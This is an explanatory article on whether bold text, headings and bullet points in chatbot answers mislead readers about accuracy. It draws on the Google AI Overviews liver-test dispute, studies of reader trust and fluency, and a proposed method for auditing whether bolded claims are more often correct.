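# Bold text, headings and bullet points in AI answers as unintended signals of confidence

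## What does bold text in a chatbot's answer tell the reader?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to put words in bold, break explanations into bullet points and add headings even to replies of only a few paragraphs. "Formatting" here means this visual structure, and "emphasis" means formatting that makes some words stand out, especially bold. In human writing, bold usually marks what matters. A reader of a chatbot's answer may also think it means that the model is sure of the bold words or that somebody has checked them, though nobody designed it to mean either.

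The issue came up in passing in a January 2026 dispute about Google's AI Overviews. A customised version of Google's Gemini model writes these summaries, which appear above the ordinary search results. The Guardian had found that a search for the normal range of liver blood tests produced a mass of numbers with little context and no allowance for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The patient charity British Liver Trust (2026) warned that, because many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, someone who wrongly believes a result is normal may skip the follow-up appointment.

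Google then withdrew the Overviews for two searches, one asking for the normal range of liver blood tests and the other using the term "liver function tests", according to *AI-generated health summaries removed* by the diabetes charity DRWF. Rewordings such as "lft reference range" still brought up a summary at first, but none did some hours after the news broke, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

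Vanessa Hebditch, the British Liver Trust's director of communications and policy, welcomed the removal but also had a complaint about layout. The Overviews, Hebditch said in remarks that DRWF reprinted, "present a list of tests in bold", and a reader could easily overlook that the numbers might not apply to the test they had actually taken. This is one spokesperson's judgment, and no one measured what readers of those Overviews noticed or believed. It is also, strictly, a remark about attention. The bold drew the eye to the list and away from the question of whether the list applied; Hebditch did not claim that readers took the bold as proof of checking. (Even what was in bold is a little unclear. Hebditch spoke of tests, while IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* paraphrased this as bold lists of numbers. The difference matters, because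 a number given as normal can be wrong and the bare name of a test cannot.)

A Google spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Google also complained, in Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete, which made the full context hard to assess.

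Google and the charity could both be right about the same list, because a range can be accurate for one laboratory's method or one group of patients and wrong for the person reading it. An answer can therefore leave the reader with a false belief even when all its statements are true and the important ones are in bold.

### From asterisks to bold type

A language model produces plain text, so it indicates formatting with markdown, a notation that John Gruber released in 2004 with help from Aaron Swartz. Markdown grew out of the habits of people writing emails and Usenet posts, according to MacFarlane's *CommonMark Spec* (2024), which tries to define the notation's rules precisely. Two asterisks on either side of a phrase mark strong emphasis. A # sign and a space at the start of a line make a heading, and more # signs make a lower-level one, down to six levels. A hyphen at the start of a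 line makes a list item. The chat interface converts these marks into HTML, the language of web pages, where the double asterisks become a tag named "strong". Browsers usually display text with this tag in bold, according to *HTML* (2012) by W3C, the consortium that develops web standards.

W3C's *Text-level semantics* defines `<strong>`, the HTML tag behind bold text, as marking "strong importance, seriousness, or urgency". In one of its examples, a to-do list, "Turn off the oven" is marked as strong while the rubbish and the laundry are not. Adding the tag doesn't change the sentence's meaning. Spoken-style stress, which has a separate tag and is usually shown in italics, can change it. For example, stressing the verb in "Cats *are* cute animals" implies that someone has disputed the statement. Web authors can therefore use the stress tag to address whether a statement is true, which is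 not a defined use of the tag behind bold.

Bold type can also mark words that have no extra importance. W3C's *The b element* describes a tag for this purpose, used for key words in an abstract or product names in a review. On screen it looks the same as the "strong" tag, which marks importance. Markdown's double asterisks always produce the "strong" tag, so a product name that a chatbot bolds only to make it easy to find gets the same tag as a warning about a gas leak. The reader has to guess whether the bold signals importance.

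A heading names the topic of the text below it, and a list separates items the writer considers distinct. Both help readers skim to the part they want. Chatbots use headings, lists and bold without being asked. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) notes headings that no one requested, bullet points where prose would have done, and bold on whatever terms the model treats as structurally prominent.

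Readers may understandably take bold text as a sign that a claim is well supported, even though the conventions for using it aren't about evidence. A human author who puts a dosage in bold has probably checked it twice, since an error there would be dangerous and embarrassing, and an editor will tend to look there too. One would therefore expect the important points in edited human writing to tend to be the carefully checked ones, but there is no guarantee that this holds for a model's output.

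### Importance, confidence and truth

A reader who meets a bold phrase might conclude that it matters, that the writer is sure of it, or that it is true. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether they can return a library book on Thursday evening, and gets this (invented) answer:

> Yes. The library is open until **8 pm** on Thursdays. There is a return box by the side door. The branch has been in this building since 1911.

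Suppose further that the facts, and the probabilities the model assigns, are as follows.

| Claim | Format | Matters to the question? | Model's confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open until 8 pm on Thursdays | Bold | Yes | 60% | No, it closes at 6 |
| Return box by the side door | Plain | Somewhat | 95% | Yes |
| In this building since 1911 | Plain | No | 97% | No, since 1913 |

The bold correctly marks the closing time as important, since that is what the person asked about. But a reader who takes the bold as a sign of confidence is misled, because the closing time is the claim the model was least sure of. Even a confident claim can be false, as the line about 1911 shows. If the library had really closed at 8, a reader who trusted the bold would have been right only by luck, because the model would have been no surer of the time.

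In the table, a claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone could check as true or false by itself. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to a claim being right, not how sure the text looks or sounds. Accuracy is the share of claims that are right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it holds at 80% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, P(true | confidence = p) = p.

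Calibration is a property of a set of claims. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred claims and sixty are true, it is overconfident at that level. If eighty are true, it is calibrated at that level, even though twenty claims are wrong. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A model that assigned 70% to every claim and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a reader tell which claims were true.

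A model's confidence is also harder to measure than the definition suggests. One way is to ask the model to state it. A prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) instructs the model to follow each sentence with a score from 0.0 (likely incorrect) to 1.0 (very likely correct). This is close to what a reader might imagine bold does, although a sentence can hold several claims. Another way is to put the same question to the model repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. A third is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. These methods are not interchangeable. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the stated score shifted with the format of the request. Agreement across repeated answers had roughly twice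 the resolution, meaning it separated right answers from wrong ones better, but took about ten times as much computing. Anyone who asks whether bold matches a model's confidence therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

### Where the formatting comes from

A language model is first trained to predict the text of a vast collection of documents, many of them already in markdown. Developers then turn it into a chat model, largely through preference training, which trains it towards answers that people, or models used in their place, prefer. In the classic version, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In the usual formula, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)), so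 equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The chat model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the chat model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. They use its choices to train models and to rank finished ones. The judge usually receives raw text, with asterisks where a person would see bold, but it can still favour a formatted answer over an unformatted one with the same content. Researchers call this tendency format bias.

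A rater comparing two chatbot answers picks a whole answer, so the choice does not show whether the facts, the tone or the layout decided it, or whether the words in bold were more reliable than the words around them. Freeburg argues that raters, many of them technical people, tend to score well-organised text more highly, and that training therefore amplifies a tendency towards structure that the model had already picked up from its training documents. If this proposed explanation is even roughly right, a model could learn to use bold because raters prefer answers that contain it, without learning to put it on the claims most likely to be true.

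### What makes a signal unintended

A signal is unintended when it moves belief though no one designed it to carry that information. Designed signals make the contrast plain. British health charities can display the PIF TICK, a quality mark for health information that depends on independent assessment. A reader who trusts a leaflet more because of the tick is using the tick as its makers meant. Liver UK (2026), the British Liver Trust under a new name, drew this comparison in November when it joined a call for government safety standards: the charity's own pages go through patients, families, medical experts and regular assessment, while AI answers do not but "still appear authoritative". (Liver UK did not say how much of that appearance comes from formatting, as opposed to fluent wording or a place at the top of the page.)

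Google's featured snippets, an older kind of search result, quote a web page in a box and put the key words above it in larger type. In 2022 Google announced that its systems could compare those enlarged words with other high-quality sources to see whether they agreed. Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* cautioned that agreement does not make the words a fact. Google describes no similar check for individual phrases in AI Overviews. Its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) states that Overviews appear where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", which concerns the whole answer, and lists factuality and format as separate attributes for review. Someone used to the snippets could reasonably assume that bold text in an Overview, at the top of the same results page, has been checked in the same way.

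If readers use bold text only to find their way around an answer, and ignore it when they judge whether a claim is true, it won't mislead them about the claim's truth, however poorly it tracks accuracy. It could still draw their attention away from a caveat, which was Hebditch's worry. Experiments can test whether readers do ignore bold when they judge claims.

If readers do trust bold claims more than plain ones, whether this helps them depends on how much more often the bold claims are right. If 90% of a chatbot's bold claims are true and 75% of its plain ones are, bold is a useful signal, whether or not anyone intended it, and readers are right to trust bold claims somewhat more. If the figure is 80% for both, they have no reason to. If bold claims are only slightly more accurate but readers treat them as nearly certain, readers can be worse off than if they had ignored the bold.

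## Do readers take formatting as a sign that an answer is right?

Nobody seems to have published a direct experiment on whether readers take formatting as a sign that an answer is right, though one may exist outside the computing literature. Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could show two groups the same chatbot answer, word for word, with bold, headings or bullets in only one version. They could then ask how likely each claim is to be true, or count the errors each group catches.

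Research on chatbot formatting has mostly looked at what people prefer. *Enhancing Trust in LLM Chatbots for Workplace Support through User Experience Design* used interviews and surveys of users' preferences. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) found in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* that better presentation raised an answer's odds of winning a vote in two of three datasets. But someone can prefer a tidy answer without believing it more, so the evidence on belief is indirect. The closest thing to a direct test used coloured highlights.

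### Coloured highlights and missed errors

*HoT* (2025) describes a way of prompting a model to tag the key facts in a question, and to tag them again where its answer uses them. The reader sees the tagged words in colour. To test whether this helps people check answers, the researchers took 60 right and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic word problems and reading-comprehension questions. They made a plain copy of each by deleting the tags, which left the words unchanged. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers as correct or incorrect, with two minutes per answer. Each student saw only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

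| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers that students accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers that students caught | 55% | 72% |

Students with highlights were faster and more accepting. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, against 28% in the plain group. The rise in acceptance was about 6 points for right answers and 17 for wrong ones, so the highlighted group was also worse at telling them apart. (The 6-point difference is small given how much the students varied, and could easily be chance. The 17-point difference is harder to dismiss.)

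The true gap in error detection may be smaller than 17 points because of how the researchers scored timeouts. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the student as having judged the answer "incorrect", reasoning that failing to verify an answer suggests low confidence in it. A student who timed out on a wrong answer therefore got credit for catching an error without having found one. The plain group was slower, so it probably timed out more often and received more of this credit.

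*HoT* argues that highlights still help overall because models are usually right. If a model is right with probability M, and people judge its right and wrong answers correctly at rates R and W, their overall score is M × R + (1 − M) × W. Highlights raise this score whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the score is about 81% with highlights and 78% without. But a person who accepted all of that model's answers without reading them would score 90%, higher than either group. People check answers to catch the wrong ones, and the highlights made them worse at that.

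It is uncertain how far this applies to bold. The highlights were designed to show that a fact came from the question, and the students had in front of them everything they needed to check the answer. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually lacks that information. They might rely on visual cues more than the students did, or might ignore them and look the dose up elsewhere.

Some visual structure makes errors easier to find. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared a model's ordinary written-out reasoning with interactive versions of it. People found the exact step with the error 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with the ordinary text. The graph differed from the text in interactivity as well as appearance, so the study didn't test formatting alone, but the result counts against any general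 rule that more structure makes readers less critical.

### Does text that is easier to read feel truer?

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. According to the theory, people notice this ease without fully knowing its source. Familiar statements are easier to take in and also tend to be true, so people learn to treat ease as a rough cue to truth. If that is right, anything that makes a sentence easier to read, including the colour of its text, could make it feel truer.

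Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when its text is easier to see. On a white computer screen, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The highly visible statements were in blue or red, and the moderately visible ones were in green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the moderately visible statements true at about chance level, and the highly visible ones true more often than chance.

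Ease of reading had a small effect on ratings. The difference between the average ratings of the easy-to-read and hard-to-read groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure called d), was about 0.13. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen rating from the easy-to-read group is higher than one from the hard-to-read group about 54% of the time. Repetition has a larger effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, covering 70 studies, found a d of about 0.49 for statements that people had met before. The equivalent figure for repetition is about 64%.

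Even the small effect may not be dependable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies that varied the colour contrast of statements. High contrast made the statements faster to read, but people didn't judge them true more often. Sudden switches from low to high contrast made no difference either, contrary to an earlier finding. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies and concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

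People can also learn to take ease as a sign of falsehood. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants did so after a learning phase in which the easy statements tended to be false. In one of its experiments, participants learned this from colour contrast and then applied it to statements they had seen before. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* found no such carry-over in a later experiment that varied colour and repetition independently. It also found that people were slower to give up the link between ease and truth when the training used repetition than when it used colour. In both papers, though, how people interpreted visual ease depended on what they had recently learned.

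A chatbot user who kept finding errors in the bold parts of answers might therefore learn to distrust bold text. But this learning needs feedback, and people often never find out which of a chatbot's claims were wrong.

Fluency research gives only a weak reason to expect that bold makes a claim more believable. The colour experiments compared easily legible text with text that was somewhat hard to make out, but ordinary black type on a white screen is already easy to read. Bold may add little, and a paragraph with a dozen bold phrases may be harder to read than one with none. Headings and lists are more likely to make reading easier.

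### The layout experiment

The main evidence against a layout effect comes from *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023), a study of 606 English speakers recruited online. Each participant read four short encyclopaedia-style texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each participant saw all four in the same layout, as screenshots of a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text. Two of the texts came from Wikipedia and two from ChatGPT, regardless of layout. After each text, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well words such as "accurate", "reliable" and "clear" described it.

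The ratings barely differed between layouts. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 in all three. The median for competence, which covers accuracy, completeness and knowledge, was 4.25 in the ChatGPT layout, 4.29 in plain text and 4.33 in the Wikipedia layout. Differences this small could easily arise by chance (p = .998 for competence and .853 for trustworthiness). Reading times and scores on simple comprehension questions were also about the same.

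Participants found the texts that ChatGPT had written somewhat clearer and more engaging than the ones from Wikipedia, and read them a little faster, but they didn't rate them as more trustworthy. This result, though from only one setting, casts some doubt on the idea that tidy formatting raises trust simply by making an answer clearer.

Huschens and colleagues changed the frame around the text. They did not compare a plain version with one that had key phrases in bold or its contents in bullet points, so the experiment provides limited evidence about bold. They also deliberately left out a set of questions about graphic design and aesthetics, because they wanted to study perceptions of the message and its source.

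The frame also changed both the look of the page and the apparent source. If people trusted Wikipedia more than ChatGPT but found the chat window easier to read, the two effects could have cancelled out. This is less likely because the plain-text condition showed neither brand and got the same ratings, but it is still possible.

These texts made a difference hard to detect. They were factual and covered uncontroversial topics, and the researchers had found no major mistakes in the ChatGPT versions. Most ratings were above 4 out of 5. Participants rated each text as a whole and never had to decide whether a particular claim was false, the kind of judgment in which misplaced trust would do harm.

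The experiment could also have missed a very small effect. With about 200 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a d of 0.13, the size of the original colour effect. The experiment is good evidence that page layout has no large effect on how credible people find accurate, familiar text, but it doesn't show whether bold makes people believe a doubtful claim.

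### Citations, length and stated certainty

Researchers have measured much more directly how some cues other than bold text, headings and lists affect readers' trust. Their results show how much an addition to an answer can change that trust even when it adds little or no support for the answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as small numbers that showed a web address when participants hovered over them. Some participants got links to relevant search results, while others got unrelated links taken from earlier participants' questions.

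Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, compared with no citations.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, and the averages suggest this, but the evidence is thin. The published analysis code treats ten ratings from one person as ten independent observations, which makes differences look more certain than they are. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference well within chance). They rarely checked, hovering over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one.

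Unlike a citation, which implies that a source exists for readers to look up, bold text gives them nothing to check. If readers take bold as a sign of accuracy, they have no quick way to discover that it isn't one.

Longer explanations can also raise readers' confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people across several experiments estimated the probability that a model's answer was right from the explanation that came with it. In the experiments that varied length, some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

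Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The data fitted a difference 25 times better than no difference (a Bayes factor of 25). But the longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data fitted no real difference about four times better than a difference.

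The worry is that formatting has the same effect, making readers more likely to believe an answer but no better at judging whether it is right. Unlike bold text, though, a longer explanation contains more reasons, and a person without specialist knowledge may sensibly give them some weight. Formatted answers are also often longer, so researchers comparing ordinary chatbot answers could easily mistake an effect of length for one of formatting.

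The most explicit cue is a statement of certainty. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people six factual answers each, together with the model's reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence that sounded certain, a sentence that sounded hesitant, or no added sentence. People accepted 96% of answers with the certain sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% with the hesitant one. Their average trust in the information, on a five-point scale, was 4.14, 3.97 and 3.75, in the same order.

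The hesitant sentence reliably lowered trust in the information, compared with no sentence. The certain sentence raised trust in the system as a whole but did not reliably raise trust in the information, possibly because people already take a plain, fluent answer as a confident one. If so, bold can do little to make a claim sound surer, and its main effect might be to make the plain sentences around it seem less certain, though nobody has tested that.

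Sun and colleagues also varied presentation, but only in the sense of when the reasoning appeared: at once, after a delay or when the person clicked a button. This made no detectable difference. The experiment did not compare bulleted reasoning with a paragraph. (Some participants asked for separate steps, so that they could see where an answer went wrong, and one wanted bullet points because they were "easier and clearer to consume".)

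### How formatting could move belief

Readers may take bold only as a sign of importance, which is how the web standard behind it defines it. If so, they would look at bold words first and remember them better, but judge their truth just as they would if the words were plain. Every result so far is compatible with this, because no one has asked readers about bold claims separately from the plain claims beside them.

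Formatting could also cause false beliefs by drawing attention away from a caveat, as Hebditch feared with the liver-test results. *Scim* (2022), which presents a tool that highlights passages in scientific papers, found that people skimming a paper turned to key parts such as bulleted lists of its contributions. It also warned that careless visual design can misdirect readers' attention.

One wrong answer in *HoT* shows how this might work. The question was how many field goals the American football player Garrett Hartley kicked in the last quarter of a game. The passage described kicks of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model left the 37-yard kick unhighlighted and answered two, and students accepted the answer. A student who counted only the highlighted kicks would also have got two. Nobody recorded where the students looked, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

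Another possibility is that readers see formatting as a sign of effort. They may assume that an author who was careful with the layout was also careful with the facts, and may assume the same of chatbots, even though chatbots can add headings with almost no effort. If so, formatting should raise trust in the whole answer, including the parts in plain type.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who made charts with ChatGPT, hints at this. Interviews suggested that the apparent clarity of a chart was one source of trust in the chatbot. Participants reported high trust and little intention to verify the output, although the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. But the study examined charts rather than text formatting, and clarity is not the same as effort. Participants also said they trusted ChatGPT because it did what they asked.

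Heavy formatting might now make readers trust a text less, because they associate it with machines. This association has some basis, since *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model it studied had its own pattern of markdown use. ChatGPT tended to bold each key point in a numbered list and add headings, while Claude used simpler lists. A reader who has seen many such answers may recognise the style in an email or a report.

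Evidence on whether people distrust machine-written text is mixed. Altay and Gilardi reported in 2024 that people are sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them (cited in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 2026). In *LLM or Human?* (2026), by contrast, people trusted a research abstract more when told that a model had written it.

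*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) is more relevant to formatting because the AI alterations changed the posts' layout. The altered posts had about 92% more paragraphs, 64% more line breaks and 42% more words. Readers rated them almost as trustworthy as the human-written ones. This suggests that readers don't strongly distrust machine style, at least on LinkedIn, where they may be used to posts with a line break after every sentence. But the alterations also changed the wording, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of layout.

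This kind of distrust matters mainly when readers are unsure whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Someone using ChatGPT already knows that a machine wrote the reply, so they learn nothing new about its author from the bullet points.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

Suppose an answer gives a library's closing time, the location of its return box and a caveat that hours differ during holidays. Researchers could prepare four versions with the same wording: one plain, one with the closing time in bold, one with the caveat in bold, and one with headings and bullets throughout. The closing time would be wrong in half of the copies. Each participant would see one version, estimate the probability that each claim is true, rate its importance and later try to recall the caveat. Some would learn beforehand that software had chosen the bold words at random.

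The explanations predict different results.

| If this is what happens | Belief in the bold claim | Belief in the plain claims | Most telling result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers take bold as a sign of certainty or checking | Rises | Stays the same or falls | The rise disappears when readers know that the bold is random |
| Readers take bold as a sign of importance only | Stays the same | Stays the same | Readers rate the bold claim as more important and remember it better |
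| Bold draws attention from the caveat | Rises where the caveat matters | Stays about the same | Readers forget the caveat, and putting the caveat in bold removes the effect |
| Formatting looks like effort | Rises | Rises too | The rise disappears when readers know that software formats every answer automatically |
| Easy reading feels true | Rises if bold makes it easier to read | Rises if headings and lists make them easier to read | Belief rises only in versions that people read faster |
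| Formatting looks machine-made | Falls | Falls too | The fall disappears when everyone knows that a chatbot wrote the answer |

Several of these rows could explain the *HoT* result. Students may have taken the highlights as a sign that the answer was sound, looked only at the highlighted facts, or found the answers easier to read and therefore more convincing. They may also have missed errors because they spent 15 seconds less on each answer. Giving both groups the same fixed reading time would help separate the last possibility from the others.

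Several of these effects could occur at once. If half the readers trust a neatly formatted answer more and the other half distrust it as machine-made, the average effect could be close to zero even though formatting changed nearly everyone's belief. Researchers could detect this by showing each person both formatted and plain answers to different questions, then checking whether people differ consistently in how they respond to formatting.

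The experiment should also measure what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers. Its 26 participants said they trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they relied on it. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate change. Still, from a questionnaire alone, the researchers might have concluded that the interface had made people more careful. For the library answer, a better measure would be whether people check the closing time before they set out.

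A study comparing two groups would need about 930 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the original colour effect. Detecting an effect as large as the one *HoT* found on wrong answers would take far fewer people, and an effect of that size would matter much more to anyone relying on the answer.

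## Is the bold text in an answer more likely to be correct, and how can that be tested?

How far readers should trust bold text depends on whether, and by how much, bold claims are correct more often than unformatted ones. Nobody in the computing literature appears to have measured this for any chatbot. That is a little surprising, since researchers already have methods for every step, and the work would probably cost less than an experiment on readers.

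Bold text could be more or less accurate than the rest of an answer, and it is hard to guess which. A model might bold its main points, and those may well be the points it is most likely to get right. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies and checked each fact. In the first sentence, 97.1% of the facts were right, compared with 90.8% in the rest. The researchers concluded that accuracy falls in longer answers mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and moves on to less reliable ones. If the model bolded its opening facts, the bold would mark some of the claims most likely to be correct.

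A model might instead bold names, dates and figures, which models often get wrong. In a test of single facts in *FactNet* (2026), GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 34.2% of the English questions about dates and periods. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies mistakes in answers about scholarly papers, has a category for answers that get the broad concepts right and the details wrong. If bold falls mostly on such details, bold text could be less likely to be correct than the rest of the answer.

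### What models put in bold

There is little evidence on which words models bold. Freeburg's remark that models bold structurally prominent terms is based on observation rather than a count. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* counted how often each kind of formatting appeared and found, for instance, that Gemini used far more italics than the other chat models, but it did not count which words were formatted.

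In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Excessive used of "bold" formatting*, one person complained that almost half of an answer could be in bold, with "no real logic or reason". Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a volunteer-written guide to spotting machine-written text, also mentions excessive boldface, but as a possible sign of worse problems rather than the problem itself. People who complain about bold aren't a random sample of users, and nobody in the thread checked whether the bold parts were true.

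If half of an answer is in bold, a reader can't learn much from the bold about any one claim. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) found something similar when an AI system read business documents. The researchers removed one visual cue at a time and measured how well the system then did. Removing highlighting lowered its score by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing colour lowered it by 0.26. Removing bold changed the score by no more than 0.003, which the researchers put down to bold being too common to be informative.

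### Collecting answers and splitting them into claims

An audit of bold text starts with a sample of questions whose answers someone can look up. Zhao and colleagues used the names of 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, because answers about them contain specific facts and few opinions. Biographies alone would be too narrow a sample, since a model may format a biography, a recipe and a list of side effects quite differently. The auditor should use questions like those people ask, let the chatbot answer in its usual style, and save the markdown.

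The chatbot should also write the answers itself, because the ready-made right and wrong answers in some benchmarks can differ in ways unrelated to the facts. One example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Namjoo and colleagues, cited in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), used only negation, hedging and length to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, without reading the questions, and achieved an AUC of 0.715 (0.5 is guessing). An auditor who had a model add formatting to such answers could easily mistake these differences for an effect of the formatting.

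The next step is to split each answer into claims. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as a list of self-contained claims. They then asked it which words of the original answer each claim came from. An audit of bold needs that second request because a rewritten claim, such as "The library is open until 8 pm on Thursdays", no longer shows which words were bold. A short program can then check whether the original words were between the double asterisks that mark bold text.

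How finely to split an answer into claims is partly arbitrary. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that it could be divided further, down to "California exists". The four methods they compared extracted between about 7,400 and 27,700 claims from the same chatbot answers. The auditor should pick one method in advance and use it for both bold and plain text.

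Lists are harder to split into claims than prose is. A bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice, which is neither true nor false, or a report of what some company did. Often the reader can tell which only from the line above the list. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, can consider the headings above a sentence, and it discards sentences whose meaning it can't determine. If list items are more often ambiguous, an audit that used Claimify would lose more claims from lists than from paragraphs.

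The auditor then records each claim's formatting, and needs a rule for claims that are partly bold. In "The library is open until **8 pm** on Thursdays", only the time is bold, but the time determines whether the claim is correct, so this should count as a bold claim. In "**Return box:** by the side door", the bold part only names the topic, so the location should count as plain or go in a separate category. Plain claims inside lists and tables still have some formatting, so the auditor needs separate columns to record whether a claim is in a list or table. These columns also let the auditor compare bold and plain items within the same list.

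A language model could do some of this labelling. It could follow the annotation instructions in *ReFormBench* (2026), which require quoting the exact text that contains each feature and prohibit inferring formatting from the topic.

### Checking claims without seeing the bold

Whoever checks the claims should not know which ones were bold. The students in *HoT* accepted more wrong answers when they saw highlights, and a fact-checker might do the same. A language model checker might also be biased by formatting. The auditor should therefore remove the asterisks, shuffle the claims and give the checker only the context each claim needs.

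Automatic checkers are cheap and reasonably good. Zhao and colleagues built one that looks for each fact in Wikipedia and searches Google only if that fails. It agreed with the majority of three human checkers on 89.3% of 786 facts, and cost about 7 cents per answer.

But a checker can be much more reliable when it labels a claim true than when it labels one false. Fadeeva and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search label the claims in their data. About 90% of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" ones were. The researchers reviewed all the claims in those last two groups by hand, which raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91% on one model's answers. An audit of bold text would need the same review, because the comparison depends on counting errors correctly.

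If a checker makes mistakes at the same rates on bold and plain claims, the measured gap in accuracy between them will be smaller than the real gap. If the checker marks a share *s* of the true claims and a share *f* of the false ones as correct, the measured gap is (*s* − *f*) times the real gap. With *s* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.25, a real gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 7.

Checking errors are more serious when they affect bold and plain text unequally. Suppose dates are harder to look up than general statements, and the model bolds them more often. A checker that marks every unconfirmed claim as false would then make bold text look less accurate than it is. The auditor should exclude unverifiable claims from the calculation and report how many there were in each group.

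### How uncertain is the gap?

Let *b* and *p* be the shares of bold and plain claims that are correct, and *B* and *P* the total numbers of bold and plain claims. The gap is *b* − *p*. Its textbook standard error is √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*B* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*P*), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap.

This formula treats every claim as a separate piece of evidence, but claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. An answer about an obscure village may have ten errors, while one about Paris has none. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test with many questions per passage tripled once the calculation allowed for this grouping. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule from survey statistics that grouping multiplies the variance of a simple average by 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of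 items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large and the standard error is 1.7 times as large.

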